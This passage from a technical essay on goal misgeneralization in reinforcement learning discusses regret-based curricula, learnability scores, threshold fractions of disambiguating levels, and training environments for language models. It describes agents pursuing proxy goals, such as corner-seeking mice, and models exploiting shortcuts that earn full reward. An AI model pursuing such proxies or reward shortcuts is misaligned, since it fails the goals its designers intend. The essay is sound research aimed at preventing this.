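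ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. In the corner maze, this often holds for edits that move a wall, but not for edits that move the cheese. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, a corner-seeking mouse will usually still miss it after a wall moves. But if an edit moves the cheese to the corner, the regret drops to zero. The edits the designer allows therefore determine whether ACCEL makes more disambiguating levels or destroys the ones it has.

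### The minimax-regret theorem

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralization. Let V(π; Λ) be the average true return of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ. If the worst-case regret of π is within ε of the lowest possible, then for every Λ,

V(π; Λ) ≥ max V(π′; Λ) − ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level and have no regret anywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in each level. Its average regret can't be higher than that, whatever mixture of levels it faces after deployment.

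The share of disambiguating levels, α, doesn't appear in this result. In domain randomization, a failure in a rare level costs little because the level is rare, but worst-case regret counts the failure in full. The theorem does depend on three assumptions:

- **The reward is right in disambiguating levels.** If it favors the wrong behavior in some rare levels, an adversary that looks for high regret will seek out exactly those levels and train the agent on the error.
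- **Training can include such levels.** If every level available before deployment is ambiguous, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any of them.
- **The adversary is nearly optimal.** If the regret it finds is within η of the true maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on the agent's worst-case regret, which can be high even when its average regret is low. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese in all but one of 10,000 mazes and gets nothing in the remaining one, where it could have earned nearly 1. Its average regret is about 0.0001, but its worst-case regret is nearly 1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it. Some of the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained had blind spots like this. The theorem gives a good reason to train on high-regret levels, but doing well on average isn't enough for an agent to get a useful guarantee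 from it.

### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested robust PLR and ACCEL in their three games, with two ways of estimating regret. The max-latest estimate is the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its current average return there. The oracle-latest estimate replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which they computed from shortest paths. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but screening levels took extra time. In either cheese game, a run with screening took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

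Both algorithms, whichever estimate they used, produced agents that pursued the cheese in the corner maze with α = 1%, where domain randomization failed. Some combinations also worked at smaller shares. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust and generalized well in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. PLR with the max-latest estimate was the least robust.

The adversaries replayed disambiguating levels more often than domain randomization, except when they used the max-latest estimate in Keys and Chests. In theory, an adversary facing a corner-seeking mouse should play almost only disambiguating levels, however rare they are, but the replayed share fell as α fell. Each method except ACCEL with the oracle began to fail once its share dropped low enough.

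The number of levels PLR can screen helps explain this. PLR screened about two batches of 256 levels for each batch it trained on, or about 3.1 million levels in the cheese games.

| α | Disambiguating levels screened in the whole run | Training cycles before PLR has screened 256 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,000 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 3,100 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 310 | 5,000 of 6,100 |
| 0.001% | 31 | Not reached |

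PLR can fill a training batch without 256 different levels because it can replay one level many times. But a mouse that repeatedly sees the same 31 mazes may learn the way to the cheese in those mazes without learning to look for cheese in others. The warning from supervised learning about memorizing a small minority may therefore apply here, even though it seemed less relevant to training on newly generated levels.

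ACCEL can get around this by making variants of the disambiguating mazes it finds. It screened only one new batch for each training batch, so at α = 0.001% it drew about 16 disambiguating mazes in a whole run of a cheese game. In the main experiments, its edits changed the walls or moved the mouse's starting square but never moved the cheese or the dish. ACCEL could therefore turn one disambiguating maze into many, and with the oracle this was enough. Domain randomization failed in the corner maze with about 15,600 disambiguating levels. A few examples can be enough if the algorithm recognizes them and can vary the parts that don't matter.

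The researchers also tried other kinds of edit. Each edited level was the result of 12 small changes:

- In one version, the last change moved the cheese to a random square with probability α and put it in the corner otherwise. ACCEL then did worse than in the main experiments, because most copies of a disambiguating maze became ambiguous.
- In another, each of the 12 changes had a 1 in 12 chance of being of this kind. About 35% of edited levels then kept the cheese where it was, and the results fell in between.
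- In a third, the last change always moved the cheese to a random square. ACCEL then filled its buffer with disambiguating levels even when α was zero, and with either estimate of regret.

ACCEL still needed disambiguating levels to succeed at α = 0, and its edits supplied them because the researchers had decided that the cheese's position should vary. A designer could make that decision without suspecting that the corner was a proxy. But editing only the walls would not have helped, so the designer still has to allow the right kind of variation.

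Unlike domain randomization, the regret-based methods performed only slightly worse when the researchers made the proxy more prominent in Cheese on a Dish. The adversaries raised the share of disambiguating levels by about the same factor however many dish grids there were. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a prominent proxy may change how the mouse responds to a level but doesn't stop the adversary from detecting the regret.

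### When the best return is unknown

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in this game's disambiguating levels, so the mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance, and the highest return so far can be well below the maximum possible.

Suppose a mouse in a level with ten keys and three chests always spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest. Its highest return and its current return are both about 1, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about 2. In an ambiguous level with three keys, it once opened three chests and now averages two, so its estimated regret is 1. ACCEL would keep the ambiguous level and make copies of it. Copying levels makes a wrong estimate more harmful, though it helps a lot when the estimate is right.

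JTT doesn't have this problem because it can compare a classifier's predictions with the labels. If the classifier predicts landbird for a bird labeled waterbird, it has made a mistake, regardless of how a better classifier would have done. In reinforcement learning, a return of zero in a maze may not be a mistake, since the maze may have no solution. To tell whether the agent could have done better, we need the best possible return, which, as Jiang and colleagues point out, is generally impossible to know without an oracle.

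Positive value loss and MaxMC estimate regret without an oracle. Positive value loss averages the advantages from generalized advantage estimation over an episode, counting negative ones as zero. MaxMC subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return so far in the level and averages the difference over the episode. PLR originally used the average absolute size of the critic's errors, which counts outcomes worse than the critic predicted as well as better ones. Scores based on the critic's errors remain in use, for instance in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025).

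The table shows what these scores would be after a mouse has gone to an empty corner in a solvable maze and earned nothing. It ignores discounting and assumes that the critic predicts the same return throughout the episode.

| Score | No success yet, critic predicts 0.7 | No success yet, critic predicts 0 | One earlier success, critic predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value loss | Above 0 | 0 | 0 |
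| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | −0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Max-latest | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oracle-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the oracle gives the maze a high score in every case. Absolute value loss scores it highly at first, but stops once the critic has learned to assign no value to an empty corner. MaxMC and max-latest don't score it highly until the mouse happens to reach the cheese.

The choice probability q therefore matters for selection as well as for learning. If the mouse goes for displaced cheese 1% of the time, the max-latest estimate will initially miss about 99% of the disambiguating mazes it screens. But a single success has a more lasting effect than in ordinary training, because the record of it keeps the maze's score high for as long as the mouse keeps failing there. Successes are also more common early in training, before the mouse has settled on the corner. This may be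 why the max-latest estimate worked fairly well in the cheese games.

Even perfect selection changes only α, not q. If an adversary increases the share of disambiguating levels from 1% to 100%, the time for q to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in the two-goal model falls from 10,800 to 108. With labels and the same 100% share, it would be 5.6.

Another option is to train a second agent and use its return to estimate what is possible. The PAIRED algorithm, which Jiang and colleagues build on, searches for levels in which one agent does much better than another. An unsolvable level then has zero estimated regret, since both agents fail. But if both agents go to the corner, the levels that would correct them also have zero estimated regret. A second agent would help more if it had a different proxy or explored more.

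The problem may be easier for some language-model tasks. If a programming exercise comes with a reference solution that passes the tests, the best possible reward is 1 and the model's regret is 1 minus its success rate, so the designer has an oracle without having to solve the exercise. This depends on the tests being correct. If a faulty test rejects every right answer, the task would look like the one where the model has most to learn, much as a mislabeled photograph would stay on JTT's list.

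### Selecting by return or by learnability

Regret is hard to estimate, so an alternative is maximin return, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent earns least. This needs no estimate of the best possible return, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in theory that it can fail when some levels offer little reward to any agent. The adversary will choose those levels, and training then gives the agent no incentive to do better on the others.

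They confirmed this by replacing the regret estimate in PLR and ACCEL with the negative of the agent's return. In the corner maze, unsolvable mazes then made up about 80% of the buffer for most training distributions, although they make up only about 18% of newly generated ambiguous mazes. The resulting agents did badly even in ambiguous levels, probably because they rarely received reward to learn from. With the regret estimate, unsolvable mazes quickly dropped out of the buffer.

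Group DRO also minimizes the worst group's loss without subtracting the lowest loss achievable on that group. This is less of a problem on Waterbirds because a good classifier can label nearly every image correctly. If one group consisted of photographs too blurred for anyone to identify, group DRO would also concentrate on that group, even though it could improve least there.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford et al., 2024) proposes choosing levels by learnability instead. If the agent succeeds in a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. It requires only the agent's success rate and excludes unsolvable levels. ByteDance's language-model system uses a similar filter, which discards prompts on which all attempts earn the same reward.

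Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization. The two-goal model suggests a weakness in using learnability to choose levels. In a disambiguating level, the success rate p equals the choice probability q, so at q = 0.01 the learnability is about 0.01. An ambiguous level that is merely difficult, with a success rate of 50%, scores 0.25. An adversary that used learnability would therefore favor the ambiguous level, even though the agent's regret in the disambiguating level is nearly as high as it can be. With ten attempts per level, the adversary would also see no successes in about 90% of disambiguating levels and score them zero.

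There is still a case for learnability, because the factor p(1 − p) also appears in the policy gradient, so the agent learns little from a level with a low score at that moment. Regret identifies the levels where the agent has most to gain, but the agent may be unable to make progress there. An adversary could use regret to choose the levels the agent needs, then use demonstrations or added exploration to raise q in them. It could switch to learnability once the agent succeeds often enough to learn from reward alone.

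### Levels with hidden information

The minimax-regret theorem's guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything about its level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two closed doors, depending on the level, and the mouse has time to open only one. The best possible return in each level is 1, but a mouse that can't tell the levels apart can do no better than choose a door at random. This gives it a regret of 0.5 in both levels, and no amount of training can reduce that worst-case regret.

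The adversary may neglect other levels. If the mouse loses 0.4 by going to the corner in an ordinary disambiguating maze, the adversary will ignore that maze because regret is higher where the doors are closed. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman and colleagues, 2024) calls this regret stagnation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their own theorem to cover it by adding the gap between the unavoidable regret in the worst levels and that in the levels after deployment. Here the gap is 0.5 if the mouse can see everything after deployment, so it could keep losing 0.4 without violating the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest solving this with a refined objective like the one Beukman and colleagues propose, which would first minimize the worst regret and then reduce regret in the remaining levels.

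Selecting levels can also give the agent a false idea of what it can't see. Suppose the cheese is behind the left door in 90% of levels. A mouse that always opens the left door will succeed 90% of the time, and all of its regret comes from the other 10%. A regret-based adversary will concentrate on those levels until the mouse opens each door equally often. That minimizes worst-case regret, but it lowers the success rate under the original distribution from 90% to 50%.

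Reweighting in supervised learning can have a similar drawback. When a bird is hard to make out, a lake in the background is evidence that it is a waterbird, at least if new photographs resemble the training set. A classifier trained to ignore backgrounds can't use that evidence. This may partly explain why JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training.

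Jiang and colleagues addressed the RL version in a 2022 paper, *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method lets the algorithm choose which levels to play, but corrects the training data so that hidden facts keep their original probabilities, given what the agent has observed. In the example, the adversary could still choose the maze layout, but the mouse would learn as if the cheese were behind the left door 90% of the time. The correction requires the designer to know those probabilities and to be able to simulate the hidden facts. It isn't needed in the three maze games, where the mouse can see the whole level, including the cheese.

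## Using threshold fractions to design training environments

A designer can't assume that 2% disambiguating levels will be enough in a new game because it was enough in CoinRun. The share an agent needs depends heavily on the rest of the setup. In the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, domain randomization needed about 10%, while 0.001% was enough for the best adaptive method. In Cheese on a Dish, the threshold also changed with the number of grids that encoded the dish, and it fell somewhat with longer training.

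A measured threshold is still useful. It is easy to measure in a small environment, and anyone can check it by rerunning the experiment. It also gives a lower bound in a setting the designer knows well. If agents keep pursuing the proxy at 1%, then 1% is too little for that game, algorithm and budget, and probably for a harder version of the game. Success at 2% tells the designer less about other settings, because a weak proxy or frequent chance successes may have made the problem easy.

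The procedure for finding a threshold therefore carries over better than the threshold value itself. The procedure starts with the goals an agent might learn by mistake.

### Proxy goals and the levels that separate them

Langosco and colleagues sort the proxies in their experiments into four kinds, which make a reasonable checklist. An agent may learn a direction (move right), a location (go to the corner), the wrong feature of a target (its color instead of its shape) or an instrumental goal (collect keys). For each kind, the designer can look for a proxy that coincides with reward in nearly every training level, then define the levels in which it does not.

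One behavior can fit several proxies. Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than just moving right, and they needed extra experiments to distinguish the two. A designer can train without settling that question, because a coin in the middle of the level, away from the agent's path, separates the true goal from both proxies. Other levels rule out only one proxy. If the target is a yellow line that always lies at the end of a corridor, changing its color breaks the link between color and reward, but location still predicts reward as well as before.

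Each proxy therefore has its own α. Suppose five proxies each need 2% of levels. If every unusual level breaks only one correlation, the designer needs 10% in total. If every unusual level varies all five features independently, roughly 2% can cover all five proxies, but the designer then needs separate tests to find out which proxy caused a failure.

The range of variation matters as well as the share of disambiguating episodes. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun level, the trained agent could also collect coins elsewhere. Similar local variation worked much less well in the mazes, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that regret-based selection sometimes succeeded with it.

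The layout of the games may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent that has learned to move right and pick up any coin it sees will pass through most of the level, so this looser goal works almost wherever the coin is placed. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner area and look for cheese there never visits the rest of the maze. Before relying on local variation, a designer should ask whether an agent with the looser goal would come across the target in deployment.

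### Checking the reward where the goals part

Extra disambiguating levels help only if the reward in them is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but they caution that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. Designers usually test reward code on ordinary levels, where such an error may have no effect.

The two-goal model gives an idea of the cost. If the reward favors the proxy in a share w of the disambiguating levels, the expected gradient becomes

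α(1 − 2w)q(1 − q)

An error rate of 25% has the same effect as halving α. At 50% the signal disappears, and above 50% training favors the proxy. Someone who inspects 60 randomly chosen disambiguating levels and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

Some tasks have answers that are easier to check. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments that generate problems for language models and check the answers by program. Their Sudoku environment checks an answer against the rules, so it doesn't need a stored solution. For calculus, the program picks a function, gives the model its derivative to integrate, and compares the answer with the original function.

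Even when the answer check is reliable, a model earns full reward for using a shortcut that produces the right answer. The designer also needs disambiguating problems, on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

### Working backward from an effective fraction

The designer next estimates how many of the levels meant to disambiguate the goals will give the agent a signal. This requires three measurements: the share of these levels that are solvable and actually separate the goals, the share of those in which the agent reaches the point where the goals diverge, and the choice probability q. A shortest-path calculation gives the first in a maze, and a log of the agent's positions gives the second. To estimate q, the designer can run the current policy many times from the point of divergence and count how often it follows the true goal. If q is 1%, 1,000 runs give an estimate with a standard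 error of about 0.3 percentage points.

Take the illustrative inputs from the section on the agent's own behavior: 80% of levels are solvable, the agent reaches the fork in half of those, and 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain a usable contrast. For an effective fraction of 1%, the nominal fraction must be

α = 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.077) ≈ 32%

A designer who set the share at 2% would have needed sixteen times as much. Most of the shortfall comes from q being low, so the required share drops quickly if something else raises q first.

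| q | Groups of eight with a usable contrast | Nominal fraction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | None (it would exceed 100%) |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 7.4% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.5% |

If a short phase of demonstrations raises q from 0.01 to 0.1, the designer needs 4.4% of levels to be disambiguating instead of 32%. If those levels appear early in training, while the agent still follows each goal about half the time, 2.5% is enough. Going below 2.5% requires fixing the other two losses by removing unsolvable levels and starting every episode near the fork. These changes would lower the requirement to about 1% at q = 0.5, but only to 13% at q = 0.01.

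Larger groups are another option. With 32 attempts per level instead of eight, the nominal fraction at q = 0.01 falls from 32% to about 9%, but the same amount of computation covers only a quarter as many levels.

These figures hold only while q does not change. A training distribution with 4.4% disambiguating levels gives an effective fraction of 1% at q = 0.1, but if q drops back to 0.01, the effective fraction falls to 0.14%. It therefore makes sense to measure q throughout training rather than estimate it once.

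The 1% target is also an assumption. It is close to the share of blond men in CelebA, but no published RL experiment seems to have measured a threshold for the effective fraction. Even a careful calculation therefore gives only a starting point for a pilot.

### Running a pilot sweep

In a pilot, the designer trains agents at several values of α with the algorithm, observations and budget intended for the full run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues spaced their values by factors of ten, which locates a threshold only roughly. Values of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% would locate it more precisely, and runs at 0% and 100% would provide a floor and a ceiling.

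This takes little compute in the corner maze. One run with domain randomization took about 40 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, so seven shares with eight random seeds each would take about 37 hours of processor time. For a language model, the compute required can be prohibitive. ProRL-1.5B-v2, one of the models that Zeng and colleagues trained further, had already gone through more than 20,000 processor hours of RL. Repeating that 56 times would take over a million hours, so designers would have to use smaller models or shorter runs.

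Short runs can mislead in either direction. In one of the runs by Elliott and colleagues, the mouse went through its corner-seeking stage even though the cheese was on a random square in about two thirds of episodes. A pilot that ended during that stage would suggest that even two thirds is too small a share. In the Frozen T-Maze, a short pilot would have ended before the agents lost their ability to cope with slips.

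If the agent fails mainly because it has seen too little data, the threshold at the full budget can be roughly extrapolated from a smaller pilot. Suppose the threshold is 10% in a pilot with a tenth of the final budget. If the total number of episodes needed grows as 1/α, the threshold at the full budget would be 1%. If it grows as 1/α², as it does when ambiguous episodes add a lot of noise, the threshold would be about 3.2%. Keeping the share at 10% is safer unless disambiguating levels are hard to produce.

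### Fixed shares, early concentration and adaptive selection

When disambiguating levels are no harder to produce than ambiguous ones, the designer has little reason to look for the smallest share that works and can use several times the pilot threshold. Going to 100% may harm the agent's skill elsewhere, though, as it did in Keys and Chests. A fixed share well above the threshold is the simplest choice and the easiest to check.

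Concentrating disambiguating levels early in training is more attractive when their supply is limited and q is likely to fall as training continues. The evidence for this approach is indirect, so the pilot should compare it with an even schedule that uses the same number of disambiguating levels.

Adaptive selection suits cases where the space of levels is large, the useful levels are rare or hard to recognize, and the designer can estimate regret well. Otherwise a fixed share may work better.

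### Testing the trained agents

The final test should use disambiguating levels that the agent has never trained on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 256 such levels, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a success rate near 50%. The designer should compare the score with a chance baseline and separately check the agent's skill on ambiguous levels.

New levels from the same generator test only the kinds of variation the designer thought of. At least one kind is worth holding out of training altogether, for example by never placing the cheese in one region of the maze.

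Designers need to train and test more than one agent, because the random seed alone can change which goal an agent learns. If 29 independent runs all pass, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one run in ten would fail. In the corner maze, 29 runs would take about 19 hours of processor time. Developers of large models usually can't train that many, so they have to test the particular model they will deploy much more thoroughly.

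Tests for language-model agents should also cover domains outside their RL training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents with RL on one domain at a time and tested them on the rest. Training greatly improved results in the training domain but often lowered success in the others. A lower score in another domain may reflect lost skill instead of a wrong goal, so the designer needs some tasks there on which the two would lead to different behavior.

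### The number of distinct levels

A share doesn't determine how many different levels the agent sees. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this number matters in CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps, and repeated this with five seeds. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and the gap between training and test scores was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents trained on the unlimited supply saw about 2 million levels and had the best test results.

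The coin was always at the far right in these levels, so they were all ambiguous. Training on more of them made the agents better at getting through unfamiliar levels, but couldn't teach them to prefer the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

The number of distinct disambiguating levels depends on the size of the training set and on how often each level comes up:

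| Training set | Share of episodes that are disambiguating | Distinct disambiguating levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 levels, 2% of them disambiguating | 2% | 10 |
| 100,000 levels, 2% of them disambiguating | 2% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 levels, 200 of them disambiguating and played ten times as often | 2% | 200 |
| 2 million levels, each played once | 2% | 40,000 |

An agent could memorize the way to the coin in ten levels, much as a classifier memorizes a few minority images. It is unclear how many levels would prevent this. Cobbe and colleagues' figure of 4,000 is for learning the whole game, and an agent that can already navigate may need fewer to learn where to go. The 2,000 disambiguating levels in Langosco's CoinRun experiment were enough for a large improvement. Where a generator is available, the cautious choice is to make new disambiguating levels throughout training, even if the agent reuses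 ambiguous ones.

More levels can also help indirectly by making agents more skilled, since a more skilled agent will more often reach the point where the goals call for different actions. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered across platforms, Cobbe and colleagues found that once the number of training levels passed a certain point, adding more improved agents' performance even on the training levels. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually makes training performance worse. The researchers think that easier levels in the larger sets helped agents learn skills they could use in harder ones.

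*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this. It compared a planning agent, Skipper, with a model-free agent, which learns without planning, using 20 seeds for each number of training tasks. Both generalized better with more tasks, but the model-free agent caught up with Skipper only when every episode had a new task. The number of levels an agent needs therefore also depends on the algorithm.

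### Recent environments for language models

Developers of language-model agents have recently worked hard to increase the number and variety of training environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "environment scaling" for three different things: collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new environments with different rules. The distinction matters for proxy goals because a shortcut that works under one set of rules may keep working when developers add tasks under those rules.

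Several results suggest that variety can matter more than quantity:

- *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools and found that scores on a test of multi-turn tool use rose as the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 and then to 85. With 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, it did better than methods that used far more of both.
- *Forge* (2026), which trained models on optimization problems, reports an average score on unfamiliar tests of 53.6 after training on ten types of task and 53.0 after training on three, with 3.3 times less data per type. The difference is small.
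- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments with 25,000 real programming problems. The synthetic set led to better results on mathematics tests. The two sets differed in the source of the problems as well as in the number of environments, so variety may not be the only cause.

In the cleanest test, Zeng and colleagues held out 50 of their environments and trained models on up to 256 others. Performance on 2,500 problems from the held-out environments consistently improved as the number of training environments grew. They also adjusted difficulty separately in each environment, moving to harder problems once the model solved at least 90% of the current hardest ones.

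Zeng and colleagues tracked training with the effective prompt ratio, the share of prompts on which the model's attempts earn different rewards. Adaptive difficulty kept this ratio higher than any fixed range of difficulty did. The ratio is the closest common measure to the effective fraction, but it also counts ambiguous prompts if they are difficult enough for rewards to vary. A designer could calculate the ratio for disambiguating prompts alone and check that the successful attempts on them pursued the true goal.

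Developers also order tasks by difficulty. *CrossEnv* (2026) sorts its training tasks into five levels by how many environments and business domains they involve and whether the agent has to deal with a user. A curriculum designer could also label tasks by the shortcuts they rule out. Otherwise, the hardest level might contain thousands of tasks in which the same shortcut earns full reward.

### When the proxy is unknown or the reward is missing

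A designer may not think of the proxy that the agent learns. Varying everything that shouldn't affect the goal gives some protection, as in the version of ACCEL that moved the cheese to a random square. But the designer can't produce some situations before deployment, and has no reliable reward for some of those that can be produced.

If a supervisor will be available after deployment, the agent can ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right, then let it ask a second agent for actions in levels with the coin elsewhere. The second agent had trained on such levels and stood in for a human expert.

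In one set of methods, the agent asked for help whenever it was unusually uncertain about its next action. All five uncertainty measures tried led to better results than no help, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It seldom asked as it passed the coin, when help would have been most useful.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which flags inputs that differ from those seen in training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image. Even so, it did only about as well as asking at random moments, which clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because many came early in a level, before the agent had missed the coin.

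To see how much better the agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The controller given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and seemed to respond to ledges rather than the coin. The researchers suggest that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin at all.

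If that is right, an agent trained only on ambiguous levels may be unable to notice the change that makes its goal wrong. A small share of disambiguating levels might lead it to represent the coin, and so to ask for help at better times. No one seems to have tested this combination. Asking for help also has a downside that Trinh and colleagues left out of the agent's reward, and it requires a supervisor who can respond before the agent does damage.

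If the designer can produce disambiguating levels but can't score them, the levels may still help identify the possible goals. The ACE agent of Armstrong and colleagues needed only images from the first 50 steps of 50 such levels to produce its two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on that estimated reward.

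A cautious version maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, without a human choosing between them, and reached the coin in 65.42% of new levels. It achieved about 60% of the full method's improvement over just moving right, without any feedback on the new levels.

This requires much less from the designer than thousands of rewarded levels. But the result comes from one game, and the true goal happened to be one of the two candidates. If the candidates had been the end of the level and the tall wall, a person's choice between them would not have helped. The person also has to recognize the right goal from a few images, which is easy when the goal is a coin but could be much harder when a language-model agent is doing a long task.
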